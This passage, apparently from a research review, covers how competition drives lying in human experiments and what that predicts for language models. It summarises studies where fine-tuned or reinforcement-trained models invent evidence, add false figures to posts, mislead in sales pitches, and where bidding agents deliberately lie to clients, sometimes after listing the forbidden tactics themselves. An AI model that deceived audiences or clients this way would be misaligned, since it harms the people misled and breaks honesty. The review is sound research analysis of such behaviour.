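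- The bystander condition added a passive person to this lottery. The bystander made no report but received £0.20 whenever the participant received £1.20, and the reverse.

A lie in the bystander condition has the same financial consequences for the liar and the other person as a lie in the contest, but there is no competitor to beat. The difference in lying between these two conditions therefore measures the desire to win. Someone acting alone gains just as much from a lie but takes nothing from anyone, so the difference between the individual and bystander conditions measures concern for the person harmed. The difference between the contest and individual conditions shows the net effect of both motives.

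Nobody but the participant saw the die, so the researchers could not identify individual liars. They could only compare the share of HIGH reports with the third that honest reporting would produce. If everyone who rolls HIGH also reports it, and a share L of those who roll LOW lie, then the share of HIGH reports is

h = 1/3 + (2/3) × L

and so L = (3h − 1) / 2. This gives the following estimates:

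| Condition | Person who loses if the participant wins | Participants | Reported HIGH | Estimated share of LOW rollers who lied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest | A rival, who can also lie | 298 | 57.4% | 36% |
| Alone | Nobody | 247 | 53.9% | 31% |
| Bystander | A passive bystander | 258 | 49.6% | 24% |

Each estimate of the share of liars has a margin of error of about 9 points. The order of the three conditions fits a model in which people enjoy winning and dislike harming others, but the differences between conditions are uncertain. The contest produced more HIGH reports than the bystander condition (p = 0.073), which Dato and colleagues treat as significant although it misses the usual 5% threshold. The condition in which people acted alone did not differ significantly from the bystander condition (p = 0.373) or the contest (p = 0.436).

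These figures exclude 97 people who twice answered a question about the rules incorrectly, which departed somewhat from the researchers' preregistered plan. They excluded these people because 15% of participants in the individual condition failed the questions, compared with only 6% in the contest, so confusion could have distorted the comparison. Among people who answered every question correctly on the first attempt, the difference between the contest and the bystander condition was larger and statistically significant at the 5% level (p = 0.046).

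Stronger evidence for a desire to win came in 2024, when Dato and colleagues reran the contest alongside a new version of the bystander condition. Participants in the contest had to wonder what their rival would report, whereas those in the original bystander condition were told the odds. In the new version, the result depended on the report of a real person from an earlier contest, who no longer had anything at stake. In the contest, 61.8% of participants reported HIGH, compared with 52.6% with a bystander (p = 0.040). In the pooled old and new data, the shares were 59.5% and 51.1% (p = 0.007), which implies that about 39% of LOW rollers lied in the contest and 27% with a bystander.

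The gap could also arise because a rival is free to lie too, which may make cheating a rival seem more acceptable than cheating a helpless bystander. To check this, Dato and colleagues asked a separate group to rate how socially appropriate it was to lie in each condition, and paid people whose rating matched that of another participant. The group disapproved of lying in all three conditions, without a significant difference between them. If anything, disapproval was weakest in the bystander condition, where it should have been strongest if this explanation were right. However, the ratings measure what people think others would approve of, and private guilt may not follow the same pattern.

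The results also allow a rough estimate of how much people care about winning. In one extension of their model, Dato and colleagues assume that aversion to lying is uniformly distributed across people, so the share of liars rises in proportion to the benefit from lying. Under that assumption, the figures in the table imply that beating the rival was worth about 48 pence on top of the £1 difference in pay, and that people valued another person's payoff about a fifth as much as their own. The pooled data give almost the same value for winning. The estimate for another person's payoff is much less reliable because it depends on the difference between acting alone and harming a bystander, which may be due to chance.

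The net effect matters most to someone deciding whether to replace a piece rate with a contest. With the money held constant, the contest raised the estimated share of liars by about 5 percentage points compared with acting alone, but the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 7 points to a rise of 18. In the first task at Queensland, where the tournament also changed the payoffs, the share of liars was 32 points higher. The two experiments differ in too many ways to subtract one result from the other, but the contrast suggests that payoffs account for much of the increase in lying that earlier researchers attributed to competition.

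There are two reasons to be cautious about that conclusion. First, a larger return doesn't reliably produce more lies. Benistant and colleagues cite experiments without a rival in which multiplying the gain from a lie by 50 did not increase lying, as long as people feared exposure. Second, a lottery between strangers gives people little reason to care about winning. Dato and colleagues expect a stronger desire to win when success reflects skill or when the rivals know each other. Charness and colleagues found that some people would pay to inflate their output even though everyone received a flat wage and only their rank was at stake. Dato and colleagues caution that those people might also have cheated without a ranking, for instance to feel better about their performance.

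### Forty-five experiments on one question

A result from one lottery or one set of puzzles may depend on incidental details of the design. To measure how much such details matter, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, invited research teams to design online experiments on whether competition affects moral behaviour, each with a competitive condition and a control condition. They ran 45 of the designs at the same time and randomly assigned 18,123 people to them, about 400 per design. They registered the analysis in advance and published every result, so selective publication can't inflate the average effect.

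Competition made behaviour slightly less moral on average, with an effect of d = −0.086 (95% confidence interval −0.144 to −0.027). Here d is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. With an effect of this size, a randomly chosen person from the control group would behave more morally than a randomly chosen competitor about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if competition had no effect. In a lottery where about half of the people report HIGH, this effect would mean roughly 4 percentage points more HIGH reports. Dato and colleagues found a difference of 3.5 points between the contest and acting alone.

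Results varied between designs far more than chance would explain. Huber and colleagues estimate that the true effect varies between designs with a standard deviation of 0.169, about twice the size of the average effect. If the true effects follow a bell curve, competition would make people behave more morally in about three designs out of ten, even if each experiment had unlimited participants. Of the 45 designs, seven showed a harmful effect at the 5% level, two showed a beneficial one, and 36 showed neither.

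A single new study is subject to this variation as well as the ordinary uncertainty from a limited sample. Someone who picked one of the designs at random and ran it with about 400 people could expect a result between −0.477 and 0.308. Even with unlimited participants, the range would narrow only to between −0.415 and 0.246. A study can therefore measure the effect in its own design precisely and still be weak evidence about competition in general. This applies to Dato and colleagues' lottery too, however carefully they controlled the payoffs.

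The difference in the share of liars in the first Queensland task corresponds to an effect of about −0.7, which is outside that range. The Queensland students were in a laboratory and could earn tens of dollars, while many of the online designs involved much smaller sums. The Queensland sample was also small, which makes extreme results more likely.

Huber and colleagues could not explain why some designs were more harmful than others. The kind of behaviour measured, whether winning paid money, and whether immoral behaviour improved the chance of winning together explained only about 6% of the variation. Other researchers' ratings of each design's quality didn't predict the size of the effect either, although the average effect was not significant among the better-rated half. In four designs, the number of people who dropped out differed noticeably between the two conditions, and without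 these designs the average effect shrinks to −0.066.

Only 23 of the 45 designs measured cheating or deception. Eighteen others measured donations to charity or generosity towards other participants, and four measured something else. In one of the donation designs, the person who positioned the most sliders in a group of 25 won £10, and everyone then decided how much of a separate 50 pence to give to charity. That experiment might show whether competition makes people meaner, but not whether they lie to win. In 19 designs, behaving immorally could not help anyone win.

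Even the experiments that measured lying don't necessarily isolate the effect of rivalry. In one, participants earned 10 pence for every puzzle they claimed to have solved, and the competitive condition added a 70-pence bonus for claiming more than another person. Competition therefore raised the most a participant could gain from a single false claim from 10 pence to 80.

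## What the human findings predict for language models

People may lie in a tournament because they want a larger payoff, want to beat someone, or fear that the other side will lie first. Guilt and sympathy for the loser discourage lying. Each of these motives has some counterpart in a language model, but several counterparts work differently enough to change the predictions.

### Reward and the return on a lie

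Of the factors that affect lying in people, the benefit gained from a lie carries over most directly to language models. A person has to recognize that a lie would help them, whereas training can make a model lie without any such recognition. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on how training shapes what models pursue, defines a cognitive pattern as any computation inside a model that influences its actions. A pattern gains influence to the extent that the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen it, whether or not the model has winning as a goal.

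The same essay suggests that many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without some kinds of reward hacking, because training can't reinforce what a model never does. But a student who sees that a false claim would earn $24 can make that claim at the first opportunity.

In an evaluation without training, the prize is only text. An agent told that a contract is worth $1,000 receives no money, so if it lies more when the stated value is $1,000 than when it is $10, it learned to respond to such figures before the evaluation.

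### Honesty training as a lying cost

AI companies try to train an aversion to lying into their models. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, the company says Claude should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive" anyone and should not mislead people through technically true statements or selective emphasis. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) lists honesty and transparency among five values for its models. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports that fine-tuning for honesty reduced deception by models with an incentive to deceive.

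A person's resistance to lying is roughly fixed within one experimental session, although the Queensland students who began with the tournament did lie more afterwards. Training can gradually weaken a model's resistance to lying. In the earlier example of repeated retraining on winning pitches, bluffs started at 10% of pitches and became the majority in the twelfth round. If honesty training first cuts their starting share a hundredfold, to 0.1%, they still become the majority 26 rounds later, in the 38th.

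For the cost to last, something has to keep enforcing it while the model competes. Many reinforcement learning methods penalise a model for drifting away from its starting behaviour, and this penalty can do the job. Suppose a model chooses between one lie and one true statement, r is the return on the lie, and β is the strength of the penalty. In the standard version, the best trade-off between reward and penalty gives

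odds of lying after training = odds before training × e^(r/β)

The lie becomes more likely than the truth once the return r exceeds β × ln(1 / odds of lying before training), so this threshold corresponds to the lying cost c. If the model initially lies 0.1% of the time and β is 0.1, the threshold is about 0.69. A return of 0.2 then raises the rate of lying only to 0.7%, but a return of 0.8 raises it to 75%. As β approaches zero, so does the threshold, however honest the model was at the start.

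Honesty training may not cover every contest either. Anthropic applies its honesty norms to sincere assertions but not to performative ones, which both sides know don't directly express the speaker's own views. For example, a user can ask Claude to play a role that involves lying. A bluff in a game whose rules call for bluffing is arguably performative too, but a delivery date in a bid is a sincere assertion. Lies in the game are therefore weak evidence about how the same model would treat a client.

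### Wanting to win

A model could acquire something like a desire to win before anyone trains it to compete, because it learned from human text full of people who care about winning. *From personas to intentions* describes the persona selection model, the hypothesis that a model learns many characters from text and later training selects and refines a fairly stable one. In the online edition of *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic similarly expects Claude to reason with human concepts by default. A model playing a salesperson might then respond to a lost sale much as a competitive salesperson would.

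A prompt can also tell the model to win. Lies told under such a prompt are hard to interpret because the model may be following an instruction. It might have lied as readily if the prompt had told it to sell 50 watch cases.

Training on many different contests could produce a general tendency to do whatever wins, which would help in every contest, whereas a habit of exaggerating materials helps only in product pitches. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* argues that training favours the more general motivation when a model meets new situations and can tell what would succeed in them. Outside training, a general motive to win could lead to kinds of lies that the developer never rewarded.

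*From personas to intentions* notes that behaviour often fits several intentions, which makes it hard to establish that a model has a desire to win. If every win earns a reward, researchers watching the contest can't tell that desire from a response to the reward. They would need something like the bystander condition in the lottery experiment, with the same rewards and the same harm to another party but no opponent.

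### Concern for rivals and beliefs about them

Anthropic wants Claude to be honest and considerate towards the other party in a negotiation without representing that party's interests, and lets it be suspicious of other AI agents that act in bad faith. This consideration resembles the weight φ that people place on a rival's payoff, except that it depends on the rival's conduct. A developer can also set φ by adding a share of the rival's reward to the agent's own. In a zero-sum contest, adding all of the rival's reward removes any gain from lying to win. An ordinary win-or-lose reward gives the rival's payoff no weight, and training on it can erode consideration for rivals just as it erodes honesty. Concern for the rival also doesn't protect the judge, who is the person deceived in many contests.

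People often overestimate how dishonest their rivals are. In a contest run by Dato and colleagues, participants guessed on average that 57% of those with a LOW roll would lie, but an estimated 36% did. In other experiments they summarise, people who learned how much others lied tended to lie more if they had underestimated it and less if they had overestimated it.

A model's expectations about a particular rival come from its earlier training and the prompt. It doesn't remember the last contest unless the developer supplies a record. But dishonest rivals can affect a model during training even if it has no beliefs about them. If every other bidder promises to finish in 14 days, honest bids of 21 days stop winning, and the model has fewer honest examples to imitate.

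### Selection in place of self-selection

Self-selection into tournaments has no real counterpart in language models, because the developer decides how a model is trained. The nearest process is the developer's selection of winning outputs, which is worse for honesty. People who dislike a dishonest tournament can choose piece-rate pay instead and remain as honest as they were, but when a developer trains on the winning outputs, the honest outputs that lost have no further influence on the model.

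Developers also choose among finished versions of a model, and they usually test for misconduct before release. If the tests detect deception, this selection counteracts the competitive reward for it. However, a version whose deception goes undetected passes the tests just as a version that wins honestly does.

### Six predictions

Together, these comparisons suggest six predictions. They concern averages, and a single model or game could depart from any of them.

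1. Competition raises lying mainly where it raises the return on a lie. Most of the gap between a contest and a piece rate should disappear when researchers hold the return constant, and raising the return without adding a rival should produce more lies. A gap that stayed just as large at a constant return would count against the prediction. The human evidence already gives some grounds for doubt. In a market experiment by Feltovich that Dato and colleagues cite, a lie was worth most to a monopolist, yet sellers with one competitor tended to lie more. Huber and colleagues found no detectable difference between designs in which misconduct could help someone win and designs in which it could not, although their comparison had little statistical power.

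2. The rise in lying is large where the judge can't check claims, and small or even negative where a rival can expose them. Exposure matters only if the rival has evidence and the judge acts on it. If agents lied just as much under those conditions as against a silent rival, the prediction would be wrong. A fair test has to count misleading truths as well as lies.

3. Agents lie more when their rivals can lie or have lied. This should show up most clearly when a rival's exaggeration raises the claim needed to win. It would fail if agents lied equally often against rivals that they knew to be honest and rivals that they knew to be dishonest. The prediction is shakier than the first two. Benistant and colleagues found the effect in people, but Dato and colleagues cite an experiment by Dannenberg and Khachatryan that found no significant difference between contests in which one or both sides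 could lie. In a large contest full of liars, the return on one more lie can also fall.

4. Agents that are losing, or that have less to offer, lie more. A developer who can deliver in 14 days gains nothing by lying about the date, while one who needs 21 may have no honest way to win. Training has a similar bias, because when a model rarely succeeds honestly at a task, more of its winning attempts are likely to be dishonest. The observation to look for is a badly placed agent that lies no more than a well-placed one although a lie would improve its chances. An agent so far behind that no believable claim could save it is a different case, and the prediction doesn't cover it. If the gap remained when a lie was worth the same to both agents, that would suggest something closer to the income goals that Necker and Paetzel propose for people.

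5. Selecting winners spreads deceptive strategies even if no agent sets out to deceive. This requires that the model sometimes produces deceptive outputs and that they win more often than honest ones. If both conditions held and repeated training on the winners still left the rate of deception unchanged, the prediction would fail. So would a finding that deception spreads only among models whose reasoning contains a plan to mislead.

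6. The average effect of rivalry alone is small and varies with the design. A large effect in the same direction across many different tasks, with the return and the risk of exposure held constant, would refute it. One large effect in one task would not. If models varied across designs as much as people did in the study by Huber and colleagues, detecting an average effect of the human size with 80% power would take about 42 designs of 400 participants each. Even with unlimited participants it would take about 30. Running one model thousands of times in one game is no substitute.

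### Self-play, debate and multi-agent reinforcement learning

In self-play, the two copies learn together, so how much a lie helps changes during training. If they play a zero-sum game and can only talk, each should eventually learn to ignore what the other says. False statements may continue because they carry no penalty, but they no longer deceive the opponent. A researcher who counts false statements could then conclude that the model is getting worse, even if measurements of the opponent's beliefs show no deception. Win rates can't reveal deception either, because two identical copies each win half the time on average however much they lie. The danger arises when the model talks to a listener that is easier to deceive than its copy, such as a judge whose weights stay fixed.

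Debate adds an opponent with a reason to expose lies, so the second prediction applies most directly. Lying should become less common on points where the opponent has evidence that the judge can check. It should persist where the judge can't follow the rebuttal, and falsely accusing an honest opponent may also help a debater win there. When the developer assigns one debater the wrong answer, that debater is in the same position as the bidder who needs 21 days. Under the fourth prediction, most of the lies should come from that debater.

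For multi-agent reinforcement learning generally, the prediction depends on which agents share a reward. Agents with opposed rewards should lie to each other when the other side believes them, but less when they meet repeatedly and keep records of broken promises. A shared reward removes most reasons to lie to a teammate, but it does not protect outsiders. Dato and colleagues describe an experiment by Conrads and colleagues in which people who split their earnings equally with a partner lied about their results more often than people paid individually. Sales agents on a joint commission might therefore tell each other the truth about what the watch case is made of and still falsely tell the customer that it is silicone.

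## Training on an audience's choice between rival messages

If misleading messages win more often than honest ones, a developer who trains on the winners should get a more misleading model, even if nobody intended it. El and Zou's experiments come closest to testing this fifth prediction with an audience as the judge.

### How the training worked

El and Zou set up three tasks in which a model wrote a short message from a source text. The tasks were selling a product, based on Amazon descriptions of electronics; running for office, based on biographies of candidates for the US Congress; and posting about the news, based on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Each task used 1,024 sources for training and another 1,024 for testing.

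The model wrote two messages for each source, with some written reasoning before each. The audience was 20 characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Each character saw only the messages, commented on both, and picked one. El and Zou kept the message with more votes, along with its reasoning, and discarded the other.

They then fine-tuned two small models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, on the winners. Training reduces a quantity called the loss, which in the simpler version is

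L(θ) = −E[log π(m | a)]

Here a is the source, m is the winning message with its reasoning, π(m | a) is the probability that a model with weights θ writes m when given a, and E is the average over all sources. A smaller loss means the winning texts have become more probable. The formula contains no term for truth. It also leaves out the margin of victory, so a message that wins by 11 votes to 9 counts as much as a unanimous choice.

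The second version also trains the model to predict the audience's 20 comments, t₁ to t₂₀, on the two messages m₁ and m₂:

L(θ) − λ × E[log π(t₁ | a, m₁, m₂) + … + log π(t₂₀ | a, m₁, m₂)]

The weight λ was 1. El and Zou added the comments because a vote applies to the whole message, whereas a comment can identify the phrase that appealed to a customer. In both versions, the model was trained on the data once, so there was only one round of selection.

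### How much deception increased

The table shows the share of messages that GPT-4o, acting as auditor, flagged before and after training. It also shows the trained model's win rate against the untrained one, where 50% is a tie. The first figure in each pair is for training on winners only, and the second is for training on winners and comments.

| Task and model | What the auditor flagged | Before training | After training | Win rate |
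|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.43% / 1.27% | 50.1% / 50.5% |
| Sales, Llama | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.41% / 2.60% | 56.3% / 55.9% |
| Elections, Qwen | Added figures | 5.70% | 6.97% / 7.23% | 52.4% / 53.0% |
| Elections, Llama | Added figures | 5.08% | 6.41% / 6.41% | 54.2% / 54.9% |
| Social media, Qwen | Added figures | 1.66% | 3.97% / 4.79% | 55.4% / 57.5% |
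| Social media, Llama | Added figures | 7.78% | 6.64% / 5.53% | 52.8% / 52.4% |

El and Zou summarise these results as relative changes. On social media, they report that Qwen trained with comments got 7.5% more engagement and produced 188.6% more disinformation. In absolute terms, about three more posts in every hundred contained a number that was not in the article. In one case, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing and the trained model's post gave 80.

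The sales headline is much weaker. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the first figure comes from Llama trained on winners only and the second from Llama trained with comments. The 14.0% rise is from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more pitches in a thousand. The auditor checked the pitches three times and flagged 18, 26 and 26 of the untrained model's 1,024 pitches and 28, 26 and 26 of the trained model's, so the whole difference comes from one pass. "Increase in sales" also overstates the result, since every customer had to buy one of the two products and total sales couldn't rise. The election headline similarly combines Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increase in disinformation.

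Qwen's sales pitches don't fit the idea of a bargain well, because misrepresentation rose by more than half, from 0.91% to 1.43%, with almost no gain in win rate. But that rise is only about five extra pitches out of 1,024, which could easily be chance. On a simple test that treats every message as independent, only three of the twelve changes in the table are significant at the 5% level: Qwen's two increases on social media and Llama's decrease there after training with comments. Ten of the twelve changes are increases, which is some evidence of a general rise, but they aren't independent because both versions of a model share the same starting rate.

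El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Misrepresentation in sales rose again, by 18% on average, while disinformation in elections didn't change on average. On social media, Qwen trained with comments again reached 4.79%, but the other three trained models added fewer figures than their untrained versions.

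The repeat also shows how noisy the rates are. The untrained models had never encountered either audience, yet Qwen's starting rate on social media was 1.66% in the first experiment and 2.70% in the second, while Llama's was 7.78% and 5.86%. Llama's apparent improvement in the first experiment is probably due largely to an unusually high starting rate. Qwen's increase with comments remains whichever starting rate is used.

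Another problem is that, in sales, the auditor didn't directly check whether a pitch contradicts the product description. El and Zou based its question on the US law against unfair and deceptive trade practices, so the auditor judged whether a pitch recommends, justifies or minimises conduct that would probably count as unfair or deceptive. In their validation sample, it caught eight of the ten misleading pitches and wrongly flagged none of the others. Its results for added figures were similar, with eight of ten caught in elections and nine of ten on social media. Auditing errors that are equally common before and after training can't create an increase. But if training makes the pitches more effusive, the auditor might flag more of them for their tone.

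El and Zou checked whether real people shared the simulated customers' preferences. They showed 38 people pairs of pitches for 49 products, one written by the untrained Llama and one by the version trained with comments. People preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), close to the 55.9% in the simulation. The reported p-value of 0.00016 is probably too small because it treats all 925 choices as independent, although they come from only 49 pairs. More importantly, the auditor flagged only 2.6% of this model's pitches, so the 49 pitches probably included just one or two misleading ones. The check is good evidence that the training made pitches more appealing to people, but it provides almost no evidence about whether people are drawn to false claims.

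### Rivalry or the audience's approval

El and Zou attribute the increase in deception to competition, but their experiment can't show whether rivalry adds anything to the effect of optimising for an audience's preference. A single model wrote both messages, and its instructions didn't mention a rival. Training on separate ratings of each message would probably have taught the model much the same thing, but El and Zou didn't try it. The experiment therefore doesn't test the first prediction, that competition matters mainly through how much it rewards lying.

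This may not matter much for El and Zou's larger argument. They argue that companies, candidates and influencers have strong incentives to train models on what audiences like, while most of the harm from false claims falls on the public. They call the result Moloch's Bargain, after an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander about races to the bottom. They also expect AI assistants to make more purchases on people's behalf, which would make a simulated customer realistic. They found few obstacles to such training. When they tried to fine-tune GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service, it rejected the election task but accepted the sales and social media tasks.

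Advertisers already do something similar. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes Meta's AdLlama, a model trained with reinforcement learning on how well ads perform. *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (2025) rewards a model for the click rate of its ad minus the click rate of a human-written ad for the same product. The human ad's click rate is fixed for each product, so this comparison favours the same text as a reward for clicks alone.

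Unlike real markets, the simulation has no returns, reviews or courts. El and Zou acknowledge that the effect might be smaller with real users, who can draw on outside knowledge and punish fabrication.

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that fabrication can increase without a rival. A model plays the prosecutor in trials from London's Old Bailey. It has a list of the evidence and three turns to convince a juror, played by a larger Qwen model, that the defendant is guilty. The reward is the rise in the juror's stated probability of guilt, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. When the juror's initial probability was 10%, Qwen models with 4 and 8 billion parameters went from about one invented claim per trial to more than six after 100 steps of reinforcement learning. One trained prosecutor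 cited surveillance video from a pub, although the trials took place between 1674 and 1913.

A rival could still make a difference, because the two experiments differ in almost every other respect. The juror is unusually easy to deceive. Its instructions say that the prosecutor may withhold evidence but that whatever the prosecutor reveals "is always true". This makes it close to a judge who takes every claim at face value, so inventing a fact earns a high reward. Wei and colleagues also penalised the model only lightly for drifting from its starting behaviour, with β = 0.01. With that penalty, in the earlier two-option calculation, a lie that starts at a probability of 0.1% would become more likely than the truth if it raised the juror's belief by more than about 7 percentage points.

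One comparison is relevant to the first prediction, that a larger return should produce more lies even without a rival. After training against a neutral juror whose belief started at 50%, the smaller model invented evidence in 73% of trials. With a sceptical juror, whose belief started at 10% and so had further to rise, it invented evidence in nearly all trials. This fits the prediction, but the sceptical juror also demanded specific, well-supported proof. The real evidence might not have supplied that, so the model may have lied more because honest arguments stopped working.

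### Why instructions to be truthful didn't prevent it

El and Zou told the sales agent to stay true to the product description, the candidate to the biography and the influencer to the facts. These instructions probably kept the starting rates low. But both messages in each pair came from a model with the same instruction, so the instruction gave the honest message no advantage in the vote. The audience never saw the source, so it couldn't favor a message for following the instruction. Whenever a message that broke the instruction won, training made the model more likely to write similar messages for similar tasks.

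Wei and colleagues gave the prosecutor definitions of 11 forbidden tactics, including false information, misrepresentation and threats. Before training, this reduced the number of forbidden tactics per trial by 6% in the smaller model and 14% in the larger one, but the models soon reverted during training. In some cases, a model correctly listed the forbidden tactics in its written reasoning and then broke the rules in its argument.

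The models sometimes failed to identify their own fabrications. When Wei and colleagues asked them whether an invented claim was true, later versions made more mistakes than earlier ones, and all versions made more mistakes in the role of prosecutor than outside it. So some of the increase came from mistakes about what was true rather than deliberate lying. After extra training, the models could spot fabrications almost perfectly, but they still used about as many forbidden tactics as before.

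Changing the reward worked better. Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 for each forbidden tactic that an auditor found, and the number of tactics per trial fell by more than half. However, persuasiveness improved much less than it did without the penalty. Distortions such as invented evidence were also harder to remove than coercive tactics. These results support part of the second prediction, since lying fell when the developer's auditor, which had access to the evidence, could detect and punish it. Nobody has yet shown that a competitor would do this as well in this kind of training.

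Honesty instructions also work poorly when a model competes without further training. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026) had models write product listings for competing merchants and measured what share of the features they added were false. With a prompt to win at all costs and no honesty instruction, the share was 82 to 99%, depending on the model. Six honesty instructions lowered it to between 43% and 93%. Only a warning about the loss of reputation helped substantially, and it worked on only two of the four models.

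Yang and colleagues also varied how many merchants sold the same products. Fabrication was negligible when a merchant's product was distinctive and rose sharply when many sellers offered near-identical goods. This result fits the first prediction, and the comparison is closer to a test of competition than anything in El and Zou's experiment. It still doesn't isolate rivalry, because an invented feature is worth more when nothing else sets a listing apart.

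### Larger models and human audiences

El and Zou's two models were small even by the standards of October 2025, when the study was published. Wei and colleagues found a similar pattern in a Qwen model with 14 billion weights, which is still small. The most informative study of much larger models used human audiences and no rival message.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured how far talking with models about political issues moved British adults' opinions. In one version, a reward model trained on earlier conversations picked the most persuasive of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. With Llama models of 8 and 405 billion parameters, this selection increased the shift in opinion by 2.3 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by about 2.2 points. People can evidently reward less accurate text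 too, at least on subjects where they can't easily check it.

In the same study, Hackenburg and colleagues also fine-tuned the Llama models on 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier dialogues, a method closer to El and Zou's. Persuasiveness didn't improve significantly, but this time accuracy rose. One possible reason for the gain in accuracy is that some of the dialogues came from stronger models, so the Llama models were copying better-informed text, whereas El and Zou's models trained only on their own output.

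Selecting replies with the reward model also made less difference for leading commercial models such as GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, adding about 0.6 points of persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models give more consistent replies, so there is less variation to select from. If so, a model that rarely varies its answers has some protection against this kind of selection, though a long reinforcement learning run might still amplify rare deceptive replies.

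Rewarding persuasion doesn't always produce more deception. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* reports that a model deceived in 51% of cases before training. Fine-tuning it towards business success, with rewards for outcomes or for deception itself, raised that rate by at most 8 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. The training was limited in scale, so the result doesn't rule out a moderate effect.

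### Can copying the winners explain the increase?

The fifth prediction depends on misleading messages winning more often than honest ones. El and Zou do not report whether they did, but later studies suggest that this is realistic for AI audiences. In the trials of Wei and colleagues, false information and misrepresentation were among the tactics most strongly associated with a rise in the juror's belief, after adjusting for differences between cases and prompts. Some legitimate tactics, such as logical appeals, were also associated with a rise. Yang and colleagues offered model buyers the same product with an honest listing or a padded one. The least gullible buyer chose the padded listing 80% of the time when it contained one invented feature. At that win rate, one round of selection between two messages would multiply a small share of misleading messages by about 1.6.

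But selection between two messages can at most double the share of misleading ones, even if the misleading message always wins. Qwen's rate of added figures on social media nearly tripled, from 1.66% to 4.79%, which is more than selection alone could produce from that starting rate. If the true starting rate was closer to the 2.70% in the second experiment, selection could account for the increase, but messages with added figures would have had to win about 90% of their contests.

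Something besides copying the winners' false claims therefore probably contributed. The posts about the bombing suggest one possibility. The untrained model gave no casualty figures, the version trained only on winners gave correct ones, and the version trained with comments got one wrong. If audiences like specific numbers, training could make the model quote more of them, and a small model that quotes more numbers will get more of them wrong. Readers would still be misled, but the remedy would be to improve the model's accuracy, and honesty training might do little.

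Fine-tuning a model on its own writing could also change its error rate regardless of who picks the texts. El and Zou could easily test this by training another copy of Qwen on a randomly chosen message from each pair. If its error rate rose as much, the audience's choices would not be the cause of the increase.

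## Learning from wins and losses: bidding, bargaining and hidden-role games

In bidding, bargaining and hidden-role games, agents talk with the other side, whereas El and Zou's sales agents never interacted with a competitor. A learning agent finds out afterwards whether it won or how much it earned. Some of these agents learn by rewriting their own instructions, others through changes to their weights.

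### Bidders that rewrite their instructions

Ying and colleagues wrote 50 bidding scenarios and tested six models from 2025, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Two bidders pitch to a client that can't see their true abilities. The paper prints only one scenario in full. It has a 14-day deadline and a $5,000 budget, and neither bidder can meet both. A junior developer is within the budget but needs 21 days, while a senior rival could finish in 10 days but charges $6,500. The client's prompt nevertheless includes the question of whether each bidder explicitly promised to meet the requirements, which favours a bidder who falsely promises to do so.

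Before any learning took place, 84 to 94% of single pitches contained at least one false claim when the instructions didn't mention deception, and 90 to 98% did when the instructions explicitly permitted it. Letting the bidders debate and question each other made little difference. False claims still appeared in 80 to 92% of sessions when the instructions didn't mention deception. The second prediction, that lying would become less common where a rival can expose it, gives no reason to expect much of a fall here, because these rivals had no evidence to show the client.

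One bidder then revised its strategy after a session, while its rival did not. With permission to deceive, Qwen's win rate rose from 12% to 56%. Without permission, Qwen's win rate rose from 8% to 44% and GPT-5's from 6% to 48%.

Deception increased much less than win rates. Without permission, the share of sessions with a false claim rose by 4 to 8 percentage points, depending on the model, and the average number of false claims per session rose by less than half a claim. With permission, Qwen made slightly fewer false claims after the revision than before (3.82 per session against 3.88), although it won more than four times as often. It might have won more because its lies were more effective or because its pitches improved in other ways.

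The jump in win rates is hard to interpret. Two bidders compete for each contract, so their win rates should add up to 100%, as they do in the debates. But in the baseline of single pitches, Qwen won 12% of contracts as the first bidder and 2% as the second, so the client apparently chose neither bidder most of the time. The learning sessions lasted five rounds. If the contests after the revision did too, some of the increase may have come from the client usually picking someone in the five-round format. An average bidder would then win half the time, and only Qwen did better than that.

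One of the deception measures is also inconsistent. A single pitch has only one turn, so the share of turns containing a falsehood should equal the share of sessions containing one, but the paper's figures for Qwen are 70% of turns and 94% of sessions.

In a smaller experiment with three models and ten scenarios, Ying and colleagues steered how agents revised their strategies. They told some agents not to lie, because getting caught would ruin their reputation, and told others that strict honesty was a disadvantage and that they should win at all costs. After the advice not to lie, Gemini won every contract, and about 40% of its turns contained deception, compared with 82% when it revised its strategy freely. But Gemini and Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, made more false claims, at 5.3 to 5.4 per session against roughly 3.7 after free revision. Ying and colleagues interpret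 the increase as extra rhetorical effort, but they define the measure as a count of deceptive claims. By that definition, the advice led these agents to tell more lies in fewer of their turns, so their success is weak evidence about whether honest bidders can win. The agents' basic instructions still permitted deception, which may have weakened the advice.

The agents' written reflections suggest that most of the deception was deliberate. When the agents revised their strategies freely, Gemini decided to deceive in 80% of turns and Qwen in 60%. The study therefore can't test one part of the fifth prediction, that selecting winners spreads deception even when no agent sets out to deceive.

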